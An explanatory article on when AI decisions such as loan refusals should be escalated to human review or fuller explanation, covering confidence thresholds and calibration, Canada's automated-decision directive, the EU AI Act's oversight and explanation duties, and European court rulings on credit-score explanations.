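# Escalating AI decisions to human review and fuller explanation

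## What escalation is and when it pays

Escalation means moving a case from an automated output to human review, a fuller explanation, or both. Lenders, hospitals, public agencies and software companies use it where an AI system handles most routine cases well but some cases badly, and where checking every case by hand would cost more than it is worth. The mathematics goes back to 1950s work on machines that read printed characters and could leave a smudged one unidentified.

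A woman applies online for a loan, and the bank's system predicts that she will not repay and proposes a refusal. The bank can send the refusal with a one-line notice, pass the file to a loan officer who may overturn the proposal, or keep the decision automatic and explain to her in detail what produced it.

Escalation combines three choices that the bank can make separately. The bank decides when a file leaves the automatic route, who receives it (a junior officer, a credit specialist or perhaps a second model), and how much explanation to give and whether it goes to the officer, the applicant or both. For example, a bank might explain every refusal without reviewing any, or review every large loan but show its officers only a score. The reviewer is the person who checks or makes the decision after escalation, and the affected person is the applicant. Explanation depth ranges from a general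 notice to the factors, weights and alternatives behind the individual decision.

### What starts an escalation

The simplest trigger, or condition for escalating a case, is high stakes. The bank, for example, sends every loan above a certain sum to an officer, regardless of the system's confidence. Engineers have paid more attention to low confidence as a trigger. The system estimates how likely its output is to be right and passes the case to a person if the estimate is too low, which is called deferral. The share of cases still decided automatically is the coverage, and raising accuracy usually lowers it. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, measured this trade-off on 10,000 hospital stays that a model sorted into care pathways. When the model decided every case, its accuracy was 35%. When it decided only the cases with a confidence score of at least 0.6, accuracy rose to 86%,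 but coverage fell to 8%.

Escalating only low-confidence decisions misses the cases where the system is wrong but its confidence is high, and unfamiliar inputs produce many of these. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates ambiguous inputs, where the facts on file fit either answer, from novel ones, which resemble nothing in the training data. An applicant with a middling income and a few late payments is ambiguous. An applicant whose whole income arrives in a foreign currency may be novel, and the model may still report high confidence.

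Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, illustrate how much these two triggers can differ. Their classifier predicted whether the Columbia River at one site would be warmer than 18°C, a temperature that can harm salmon, and it was right on 92.7% of test days. At ten other river stations it was wrong on 33.6% to 82.8% of days, yet a rule based on confidence sent only 8.2% to 35.6% of those days to review. A check on distance from the training data flagged every day at every station, which amounts to switching the system off. Assuming a reviewer who never errs, reviewing every day was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten stations.

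A bank can also run several models and escalate the files on which they disagree. Doku tested this on film ratings made later than the training data. Setting aside the quarter of predictions on which five models disagreed most reduced the typical error from 1.024 to 1.001 rating points. Setting aside the quarter based on the fewest past ratings raised it slightly, from 1.027 to 1.035. A count of past ratings shows where data are missing, but not where tastes have changed since. A bank lacks data when a new customer has no credit history, and its data become a poorer guide for every customer when interest rates rise.

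A request for review by the affected person doesn't depend on a signal from the system. An applicant may know that she cleared a debt last month that her file still lists, and a confidence estimate computed from the file cannot reflect that.

In a random audit, the bank sends a sample of files to officers regardless of the system's output, to catch errors that the other triggers miss and to measure how often automatic decisions are wrong. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on US food-assistance payments, supports looking beyond the flagged cases. When the simulated AI flagged 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, instead of 80%, 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target by reviewing flagged cases alone. The number rose to 25 when they added ordinary review, which can find errors in unflagged cases.

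An audit that finds no errors is strong evidence of a low error rate only if it covers many cases. Lonkar (2026) calculates in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* that an auditor needs about 2,995 independent cases without a single error to show, at the customary 95% confidence level, that the error rate is below one in a thousand.

### What an explanation can contain

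The bank could explain the refusal in several ways. Feature attribution scores each input's influence on the output: "Existing debt lowered your score by 40 points and a short time in your job by 15, while your income raised it by 10." A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed the outcome: "With debts of €6,000 instead of €9,000, you would have received the loan." An example-based explanation uses similar past cases: "Of the 20 earlier applicants most like you, 12 fell behind on their payments."

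An officer who sees the attribution knows to check the €9,000 of debt. The counterfactual is more useful to the applicant, who learns what she could change. But it describes how the system behaves, so paying off €3,000 may change the output without much changing her ability to repay. The officer can also check whether the 20 people in the past cases really were like her. Any of these explanations can be accurate even if the refusal is wrong, because each describes how a model reached its output, and the model may be poor.

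For a reviewer, the underlying documents may matter more than all of this. Lonkar, writing about software that reads financial documents, proposes showing the reviewer the extracted value beside an image of its source passage, with the system's confidence and the result of any consistency check. The reviewer can then tell a misread digit from a lost minus sign. Similarly, the loan officer would see the payslip beside the income figure.

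### Confidence and calibration

Confidence is the system's estimate of the probability that its output is correct. Calibration is how closely that estimate matches its actual accuracy. If the bank's system gives 90% confidence to 1,000 decisions and 900 of them are correct, it is calibrated at that level. If 800 are correct, its confidence is ten percentage points too high.

According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), the most common measure of calibration is expected calibration error. The evaluator groups outputs into bands by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more outputs. The Brier score instead averages the squared difference between each output's stated probability and its outcome, which counts as 1 if the output is correct and 0 if it is wrong. For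 an answer given with 90% confidence, the squared difference is 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used the Brier score on 15 large language models, each of which answered 200 multiple-choice questions and stated its confidence. Random guessing among four options, with an honest 25% confidence, scores 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that, some of them in spite of reasonable accuracy.

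A badly calibrated system may still rank cases usefully. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to estimate its chance of solving each open problem on a list in geometric analysis, then had it try. On the 87 problems that remained after an audit of the list, the average estimate was 61.7%, but the model solved only nine, or 10.3%. Even so, a solved problem had a higher estimate than an unsolved one about 71% of the time. A bank with a system like this could sensibly send officers the tenth of files the system is least confident about, but it could not use a fixed threshold such as "review everything below 90%".

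After training a model, engineers correct its calibration with methods such as Platt scaling and temperature scaling, which fit an adjustment to cases with known outcomes. This is harder in lending because the bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

### The threshold rule

Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated the reading machine's choice as a problem in statistical decision theory. The aim was to minimise the expected loss, or to make the fewest errors at a given rate of rejection. Chow developed the subject further in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), and the literature on this "reject option" still calls the resulting policy Chow's rule. In the modern form given by Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, the system picks the answer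 with the lowest expected loss and abstains when that loss exceeds the loss assigned to abstaining. They also prove that the same kind of threshold is optimal when a designer instead fixes a maximum error rate or a minimum coverage. So a bank that cannot estimate what a review costs can start from the number of officers it employs when setting its threshold.

A single price for abstaining hides the fact that the reviewer makes mistakes too. To bring them into view, let p be the system's confidence, L the loss from a wrong decision, r the cost of a review and h the reviewer's error rate. An automatic decision is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)L. A review costs r whatever happens, and the reviewer then errs with probability h, for an expected cost of r + hL. Escalation is the cheaper course when

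(1 − p)L > r + hL

or, dividing both sides by L, when

1 − p > h + r/L

Lonkar proves the same condition for fields in financial documents. Escalating a field pays only if the system's chance of being wrong exceeds the reviewer's by at least the cost of the review divided by the loss from an error.

Suppose a review costs €20 and the officer errs in 5% of cases. For a small loan, where a wrong decision costs €400, r/L is 5%, so the bank should escalate when the system's chance of error is above 10%, that is, when its confidence is below 90%. For a large loan, where a wrong decision costs €20,000, r/L is 0.1%, so the bank should escalate when confidence is below 94.9%. A file at 92% confidence falls between these thresholds. On the small loan, the expected cost is €32 for the automatic decision and €40 for the review, so the system should decide. On the large loan, the expected costs are €1,600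 and €1,020, so the file should go to the officer.

In a yes-or-no decision, the system's confidence never drops below 50%, because it would then choose the other answer. With these figures, a review therefore never pays for itself when the loss is under about €44.

More importantly, the threshold never reaches 95%, which is one minus the officer's own error rate. It approaches that ceiling as L grows and r/L approaches zero. Multiplying the loss by fifty moved the threshold by less than five points, and further increases barely move it. At 97% confidence on the large loan, the automatic decision has an expected cost of €600, against €1,020 for review. A larger loss would widen that gap, because the officer is more likely to be wrong than the system.

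Higher stakes justify a better reviewer. Suppose a credit specialist costs €200 a file and errs in 1% of cases. The extra €180 lowers the error rate by four percentage points, which is worthwhile once the loss from an error exceeds €4,500. On the large loan, using the specialist cuts the expected cost of review from €1,020 to €400 and raises the threshold to 98%. Sending more high-value files to the same ordinary officers doesn't lower the expected cost of reviewing each file or raise the threshold.

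When to review depends heavily on which losses the bank includes in L. A wrong approval may cost it the unpaid loan, while a wrong refusal costs it some interest and may cost the applicant far more, so approvals and refusals need different thresholds for review. In their river study, Yu and colleagues set the loss from a missed warm day at 100 times that of a review, and the loss from a false alarm at three times. If the reviewer makes no errors, a prediction of "safe" goes to review once its chance of error exceeds 1%, and a prediction of "too warm" once it exceeds 33.3%. By the same arithmetic, a bank that counts only its own losses will review very few refusals.

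### When a fuller explanation pays

The rule extends to explanations given to the reviewing officer. Suppose an explanation costs x per case to produce and read, and lowers the officer's error rate from h to h − d. The expected cost of review is then r + x + (h − d)L with the explanation and r + hL without it, so the explanation is worth giving when d is greater than x/L.

A €4 explanation pays for itself on the small loan only if it lowers the officer's error rate by more than 1 percentage point, which means preventing more than one error per hundred reviews. On the large loan, the reduction only has to exceed 0.02 of a percentage point, or one error per five thousand reviews.

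| Loss from a wrong decision | Escalate below this confidence | Cut in reviewer error at which a €4 explanation breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| €400 | 90% | 1 percentage point |
| €2,000 | 94% | 0.2 points |
| €20,000 | 94.9% | 0.02 points |
| €200,000 | 94.99% | 0.002 points |

As the stakes rise, the case for review levels off, while the case for explanation keeps getting stronger if the explanation helps. But an explanation can also make a wrong output more persuasive and so increase overreliance, which is following AI advice when it is wrong. When that happens, d is negative, so the explanation isn't worth giving at any stakes, and the harm grows with L. In *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, a review of 50 works, Moghaddam and Alipour (2026) report that explanations increase acceptance of AI output more than they help people and AI outperform either alone.

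A good explanation also makes review more attractive. If the €4 explanation cuts the officer's error rate from 5% to 3%, reviewing the small loan costs €24 and the threshold rises from 90% to 91%.

None of this measures the value of an explanation to the applicant, who can use it to correct a fact, contest the refusal or plan a better application. That value does not show up in the officer's error rate unless the applicant asks for a review.

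### What the rule assumes

The rule relies on p being accurate. If the system reports 95% confidence on small loans but is right only 85% of the time, the bank will decide those files automatically at an expected cost of €60 each, when a review would have cost €40. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Hendrickx and colleagues add that a single threshold assumes confidence is equally reliable everywhere. A system that is well calibrated for salaried applicants but overconfident about the self-employed needs two thresholds or recalibration.

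An error in p does damage when it moves a case across the threshold for escalation, but not every error does. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of an abstention penalty of 0.2, where any probability above 0.8 leads to the same automatic answer, whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. On familiar data, the simple threshold rule can be hard to beat. In the river study, its loss was 0.416 review units a day, compared with 0.567 for a deferral rule learned from data, even though the learned rule was slightly better at ranking errors.

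The second assumption, that the reviewer errs equally often on all cases, is probably the less realistic one. In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) studied chains of models in which a small model may pass a case to a larger one. The same algebra also applies when the second decider is a person. The best rule compares the two deciders' chances of being right on each case. Escalating whenever the first decider's confidence falls below a threshold gives the same result if the second's error rate is constant, but can go badly wrong if the second is a specialist who is good at only some cases.

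Suppose the system is 75% confident about an applicant with almost no credit history. If a wrong decision loses €400, the automatic decision has an expected cost of €100. The rule assumes that officers make errors 5% of the time, which puts the cost of review at €40. But applicants with so little history are hard for officers to judge too. If officers get 30% of these cases wrong, review costs €140, and escalation leads to more errors at a higher cost. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019) therefore calls for estimates of both human and algorithmic error in each case, with human error depending on the effort spent. Such estimates are scarce. Moghaddam and Alipour found that only 10 of the 50 works they reviewed modelled uncertainty about the human side.

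Yu and colleagues show that escalation raises overall accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the system on the escalated cases, which in their data meant more than 93.05% of the time. Simulated reviewers who were right 90% of the time lowered accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, while those who were right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%.

An organisation can measure this by keeping the separate counts Lonkar recommends: machine errors that reviewers correct, machine errors they accept, and correct outputs they make worse. In a yes-or-no decision, the last two together make up h.

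The cost of a review also varies. *Queue & AI* (2026) argues that this cost should include the delay each review imposes on other cases waiting for the same reviewer. If a busy month doubles the officer's effective cost to €40, the threshold drops from 90% to 85% for the small loan, but only from 94.9% to 94.8% for the large one. A backlog therefore pushes small cases out of human review first.

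## How Canada and the EU tie explanation to stakes

The threshold rule requires an estimate of the loss from a wrong decision. A bank can estimate this for each loan, but a government writing rules for many different systems needs a coarser measure. Canada scores each automated system that its federal departments use for decisions about people and assigns it one of four levels. The European Union lists the uses it regards as high-risk and applies the same duties to all of them.

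### How Canada scores a system

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* took effect in April 2019. It covers administrative decisions, meaning official decisions that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as granting a visa or stopping a benefit. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive also applies to partly automated decisions, even where an officer makes the final decision.

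The government bases proportionate duties on administrative law. The directive's 2023 text defines procedural fairness as a principle whose requirements increase with the significance of a decision and its effect on rights and interests. Someone about to lose the right to stay in the country is owed more procedural protection than someone waiting for a routine permit, and the four levels apply that idea to software.

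To find the level, the department fills in a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The May 2026 version has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Questions about data carry up to 55 points and questions about impact up to 52. The rest cover the project (22), the system (17), the algorithm (15) and the type of decision (8). A score of up to 25% of the maximum is Level I, up to 50% is Level II, up to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

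Another 41 questions cover safeguards such as consultation, audit trails, privacy and ways to challenge a decision. They carry up to 77 points, and a department that earns at least 80% of these deducts 15% from its risk score. For example, a system with 95 risk points scores 56%, which is Level III and requires a person to make the final decision. The deduction lowers its score to 48%, which is Level II, where the system may decide alone.

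The directive's descriptions of the levels emphasize how long a decision's effects last and whether they can be reversed. Level I decisions tend to have brief effects that the department can reverse, and Level II effects are short-term and probably reversible. Level III effects are ongoing and hard to reverse, and Level IV effects are permanent. This fits the threshold rule. If an officer can restore a wrongly stopped benefit next week, the loss from the error is small, and so is the value of checking the decision beforehand. That holds only if somebody notices the error, which usually means the affected person has to complain.

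Reversibility and duration count for less in the score itself. They are two of the topics in the impact section, which also covers rights, health, economic interests and the environment. The whole section makes up 31% of the available points, so a system with the maximum impact score and no points elsewhere would land at Level II. That is unlikely, because a system with grave effects will usually handle personal data and score points for that too. Still, an irreversible effect does not by itself put a system at Level IV, although the description of that level suggests it would.

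### What each level requires

The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, after its fourth review. The table is based on the wording proposed for that revision in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). The Secretariat's current guidance uses the draft's numbers for the reporting clauses but new numbers for some others, so the wording in force may differ from the draft in places.

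| Level | Notice | Explanation | Peer review | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Plain-language notice on every service channel | General account of how the system works, published online | None | System may decide alone; staff check quality and can override it |
| II | Same as Level I | Level I account, plus an individual explanation with every denial of a benefit or service and every regulatory action | At least one outside expert or advisory board, with the review or a summary published | Same as Level I |
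| III | Level I notice, plus directions to the published account | Same as Level II | Same as Level II | A person reviews the output and makes the final decision |
| IV | Same as Level III | Same as Level II | At least two experts, with the review or a summary published | Same as Level III |

The individual explanation must set out the principal factors behind the output, such as the decision tree or the weights of certain factors, and how officers used that output. This is a form of feature attribution, with an account of the officer's role added. The level determines whether a department owes individual explanations at all. If it does, each refusal triggers an explanation without the affected person having to ask.

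Explanations become fuller only once, between Levels I and II, so someone refused a modest benefit by a Level II system gets the same kind of explanation as someone who suffers a permanent loss at Level IV. The threshold rule's argument for fuller explanations at higher stakes doesn't settle whether this is right, because it concerned explanations for the reviewing officer, and these go to the affected person. For officers, the draft increases training, from a general introduction at Levels I and II to recurring instruction in how the system works at Levels III and IV.

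The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* describes the 2025 changes as greater transparency, stronger accountability of senior officials, and better testing and monitoring. Much of the detail in the draft concerns Level I, the lowest level. The 2023 text required no notice, staff training or senior approval for Level I systems. The draft would require all three, with an assistant deputy minister giving the approval. It would also remove the option of replacing peer review with an article in a peer-reviewed journal, and the general duty to release the government's own source code. A human decision would still be compulsory from Level III upward.

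### One assessment, from score to duties

One published assessment concerns Employment Insurance, Canada's unemployment benefit, which had a backlog of claims that might need recalculating. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for the project, a machine-learning model would pick out the cases with a significant effect on claimants or on the programme, so that officers could focus on those.

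The answers came to 30 points, which put the model at Level I. Under the 2023 rules, the model could work without direct human involvement in each decision. The department needed no peer review, advance notice to claimants or special approval. It did have to publish a general explanation of common results, covering the system's role, the data, the criteria and the main factors. It also had to meet the duties that apply at every level, including testing for bias, monitoring outcomes, getting legal advice and telling people how to challenge a decision.

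Under the 2024 draft, the same level would add the notice, the basic training and the approval. A claimant would still have no right under the directive to an explanation of her own case. If the model wrongly ranked her recalculation as unimportant, she could learn from the published account how such rankings work, but not why her case was ranked that way. The assessment also describes random spot checks and inquiries from claimants, neither of which depends on the level, and either could bring her case to an officer.

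A somewhat higher score requires outside review. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* for an AI assistant meant to clear a backlog of pay cases resulted in a Level II rating, so the department had to have at least one expert review the project before launch and give notice that it was using the system.

### The EU's list

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses categories rather than a score. A system is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products or if its use is listed in the Act's Annex III. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* names biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the listed fields. The list also includes assessing a person's creditworthiness, so the bank's loan system would be high-risk whether the loan was €400 or €20,000.

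The same software can be classified differently under the two approaches. The EU's list of high-risk systems includes those that public authorities use to decide who receives benefits, so a European counterpart of the Employment Insurance model might be high-risk even though the original is at Canada's lowest level. Its provider, the company or agency that develops it, could argue that the model is exempt because it only orders a queue. The Act exempts listed systems that do a narrow procedural or preparatory task without materially influencing the decision, unless they profile people. The provider decides whether the exemption applies, much as a Canadian department scores its own systems.

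Article 14, on human oversight, mainly binds providers, who must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, spot malfunctions, interpret its output, override or disregard that output in any particular case, and stop the system. The design must also help the overseer stay aware of automation bias, the Act's term for a tendency towards overreliance. Under Article 26, the deployer (the organisation using the system) must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it.

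These duties require less than Canada does at Level III. Article 14 lets a system decide routine cases alone as long as somebody can oversee it and intervene, although the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) separately limits fully automated decisions. Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watch list. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, but EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

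Even among high-risk systems, Article 14 requires oversight measures in proportion to each system's risk, autonomy and context. The EDPS (2026), the data protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions, gives similar advice in a checklist on human intervention. It recommends formal, fail-safe oversight for processing that puts people's rights at high risk, and accepts lighter methods elsewhere. Neither text has numerical brackets like Canada's, so two providers with similar systems could disagree about what is proportionate.

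Article 86 gives the affected person a right to an explanation from the deployer. It applies to decisions based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure systems. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must clearly explain the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

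Under the EU article, a refused loan applicant would have to ask for an explanation, whereas a Canadian department using a Level II system must explain a refusal unprompted. The article also specifies less about what the explanation must contain. Its "main elements of the decision" may well include the applicant's debts and income, but it does not mention how they were weighted or what the loan officer did with the score.

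### When the European duties begin

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed much of this. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026), six days before the main high-risk duties would have begun. Its recitals attribute the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and of the national bodies needed to supervise and assess the systems (European Parliament and Council, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Raposo, a legal scholar, objects in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems without fixing their excessive requirements.

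The postponement covers Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III, apart from one paragraph on guidelines. Those sections now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list and from 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. Article 14 is in Section 2 and Article 26 is in Section 3, so both are postponed.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. The omnibus did not defer it. Its amendments skip from Article 77 to Article 95, and its new list of dates leaves out Chapter IX, which contains Article 86.

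It is less certain whether anyone can use the right yet. The right concerns high-risk systems, and Article 6(2), which makes Annex III systems high-risk, is in the postponed Section 1. A bank could argue that no lending system is legally high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the systems listed in Annex III, and that lawmakers could have deferred the article simply by adding it to the list of dates.

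The bank has a better argument in Article 111(2), which covers older systems. If a high-risk system was on the market or in service before the postponed sections begin to apply, the Act binds its operators only if the design changes significantly after that date. The main exception is the Act's list of banned practices. Read literally, this frees a bank from Article 86 for a lending system installed in 2026, possibly for as long as the design stays the same. Public authorities and their providers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. An applicant refused a loan today would probably do better to rely on the GDPR, whose explanation rights do not depend on these dates.

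### Who checks the score

A Canadian department answers the scoring questions itself, and it has an interest in a low score because each higher level adds work. When it does not know an answer, the Secretariat instructs it to choose the option with the lowest score. A department that knows less about its system can therefore end up at a lower level, although not knowing how a system will affect people is arguably a reason for more scrutiny.

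Peer review is the main outside check. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), the reviewer's first task is to compare the department's answers with the available documents and confirm the level. If the assessment needs updating, the reviewer should stop until the department has dealt with the discrepancies. But peer review is required only from Level II up, so a department that wrongly scores its system at Level I need not have an outside expert check the score. The public can read the published assessment, though not necessarily the documents behind it.

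The Government of Canada's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* criticised the directive for leaving unclear what a "meaningful explanation" was, and called for more transparent and effective peer review. It also pointed out that the directive covered bias in data but not bias arising from the model. In response, the 2023 amendments added a list of what an explanation must contain and new measures on bias testing and peer review.

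Outside evidence suggests that departments applied the same duties quite differently, though it doesn't give a rate of compliance. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024) found that the published assessments varied in quality and that nearly half came from the immigration department. A witness who had worked on the directive told a parliamentary committee, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that departments had looked for the standard they were supposed to meet, but nobody had developed one.

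The published assessments also don't show everywhere the government uses AI. To assemble its first public AI register in 2025, the government had to combine them with answers to parliamentary questions, access-to-information requests and other records. Some of the gap is legitimate, because the register also covers systems that make no decisions about people.

The 2024 draft would produce better evidence because it requires departments to record complaints, unexpected impacts and cases where a person overrides the system, and to use those records to correct problems. Counting overrides is a first step toward the figures that Lonkar recommends for measuring reviewers, but a department would also have to find out which overrides were right.

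### One level for every case

The impact level applies to the whole system, but the loss from an error varies from case to case. Suppose a benefits system handles 10,000 files. A wrong decision costs $50 in all but one of them, and in that one it costs $50,000 because the claimant would lose her home. The average loss from an error is then about $55. If a review costs $20 and officers err in 5% of cases, the threshold rule applied to this average would escalate a file only when the system's chance of error exceeded about 41%.

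The grave case needs a threshold of about 5%. If the system is 80% confident about that file, the average-based rule leaves the decision to the system, at an expected cost of $10,000, compared with $2,520 for a review. Averaging obscures the case because it is rare, and the department could overlook it in the same way if it answers the questionnaire with the typical claimant in mind.

A high level can also be wrong for individual cases. At Level III, a person has to make the final decision even when little is at stake and the system is more reliable than the officer. This leaves officers less time for difficult files. The EU's list has a milder form of this weakness, because Article 14 does not require a person to decide every case.

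There are still good reasons to keep a system-level rule. The department sets and publishes the level in advance, so the affected person can know what to expect. The level also doesn't depend on the system's confidence, which can be high when the system is wrong. And some faults show up only across many files. An officer may find a single refusal reasonable, while a bias test across thousands of refusals shows that the system treats one group worse. Peer review and monitoring work at that scale, but they will not identify the claimant who is about to lose her home. For that, the department needs a trigger based on facts in her file, or a quick way for her to reach an officer.

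Canada's immigration department combines the two kinds of rule. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *CIMM* (2023), an answer to a parliamentary question, lists the department's tools for sorting overseas visitor visa applications and for spousal sponsorships at Level II. The directive would let a system at that level refuse an application by itself, but the department does not use its tools this way. Its *Question Period Note* (2026) explains that the tools identify routine applications for faster processing, while officers take the more complex ones and make all refusals.

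A newer model for study permit extensions follows the same pattern. It automatically approves the eligibility part of routine applications. Extensions take 162 days on average, according to Immigration News Canada. Files that aren't routine go to an officer, so a mistake by the model may make a student wait longer but cannot by itself get her refused. This referral doesn't catch wrong approvals, so the department needs random checks to find them.

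## How much explanation courts require when credit is refused

Since 2018, the GDPR has let people ask how an automated decision about them was made, but for years lawyers disagreed about how full the answer had to be. European courts have now settled much of that question in disputes over credit scores.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in the court papers, based on an automated check by the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK's credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a post on an academic law blog. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, and an Austrian court eventually found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by giving her neither "meaningful information about the logic involved" nor a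 sufficient reason for withholding it. The court responsible for enforcing this finding wasn't sure what the company had to disclose, so it asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

The disputed phrase comes from Article 15(1)(h), which entitles someone who asks a company about its use of her data to learn whether it makes automated decisions about her. If it does, the company must also give her meaningful information about the decisions' logic, significance and likely consequences. The article refers to Article 22, which restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Where the law allows such a decision, the person can generally demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the outcome.

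The GDPR mentions an "explanation of the decision reached" only in a recital, an introductory passage that isn't binding by itself, so scholars argued over whether the regulation contained a right to an explanation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces the dispute to 2017, when Goodman and Flaxman said the right existed and Wachter and colleagues replied.

On 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, the CJEU ruled that the right to an explanation exists. It based this on the purpose of the article, since people need to know how a decision was reached before they can contest it. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must explain the method it "actually applied" to the customer's case clearly enough for her to see which facts about her were used and how they affected the decision. A general account of how credit scoring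 works would therefore not be enough.

An explanation can also fail by containing too much. The CJEU rejected both a complex formula alone and a description of every step in the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible. It suggested telling the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. The blog post presents this as part of the requirement, but the press release says only that it "could in particular be appropriate", so a company can probably meet the standard in another way.

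Dun & Bradstreet argued that its logic was a trade secret. Companies have a legitimate interest in secrecy, since competitors could copy their weights and applicants could change whatever is easiest without becoming more likely to repay. Under the ruling, a company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court. That body, rather than the company, weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. National law may not automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

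The threshold rule would justify little spending on an error over a €10 contract. But under the GDPR, once a decision significantly affects someone, she is owed the same standard of explanation for a phone contract as for a mortgage.

### When the score is itself the decision

A lender that buys a score may not know how the credit bureau calculated it, while the bureau can say it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, Hubrig (2026) compares this to a game of ping-pong with the refused customer in the middle.

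The CJEU had dealt with this problem in December 2023, in case C-634/21, which concerned the German credit bureau SCHUFA. SCHUFA reports holding data on about 68 million people, nearly the whole adult population, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the consumer federation vzbv. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA for her data and received her score and some general information about how it was calculated, as Aussiedlerbote's *What does the ruling on the Schufa score mean for consumers?* recounts.

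The court held that the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 when a lender or other business draws strongly on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The bureau then owes the explanation, even though the lender sent the refusal. If a loan officer gives the score only modest weight among other evidence, the score is not such a decision and the right to an explanation does not arise. The quality of human review therefore affects the applicant's right to an explanation as well as the outcome.

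Several German appeal courts asked refused customers for a good deal of proof of the role the score had played inside the bank, which is hard for a customer to show. In its *Hinweisbeschluss v. 24.06.2025* (2025), the Nuremberg court said it intended to dismiss a claim against automated credit ratings, including a request for information, because the appeal obviously had no prospect of success.

### What SCHUFA must explain

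Germany's Federal Court of Justice lowered the burden of explanation on 21 October 2026, in four judgments with almost identical reasoning. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the leading case. In 2023 a man received a letter from SCHUFA with a table of every score it had sent out about him in the past year. For enquiries by the same bank, his estimated probability of meeting his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, with no explanation for the variation.

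SCHUFA compares a person's data with those of statistical groups that had similar profiles in the past. It sorts the data into types: general data (such as age), past payment defaults, recent credit activity, use of credit, length of credit history and sometimes address (Rijo, 2026, *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*). The letter graded each type from "++" to "–".

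The court held that those grades are not enough if the man has a right to an explanation. SCHUFA would then have to explain the criteria behind its grade for each data type and how it weights the types against one another. It would also have to address obvious puzzles, such as widely differing scores, but would not have to disclose the formula or every step of the calculation. The court rejected SCHUFA's general claim that such an explanation would reveal a trade secret, and left a court or data protection authority to weigh any specific conflict, as the CJEU requires. According to Blasek (2025), the same court had protected the weights as a trade secret in 2014, under an older German law.

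The right applies only if the score played a decisive part in a business's decision about a contract with the claimant. To establish this, the claimant must show that SCHUFA sent a score to a business and that the business, or a company affiliated with it, made an unfavourable decision at around the same time. The court then presumes that the score was decisive, and SCHUFA has to cast doubt on that. SCHUFA can't do so just by pointing out that banks have a legal duty to assess creditworthiness themselves, because the duty doesn't show how much weight a bank gives the score in practice.

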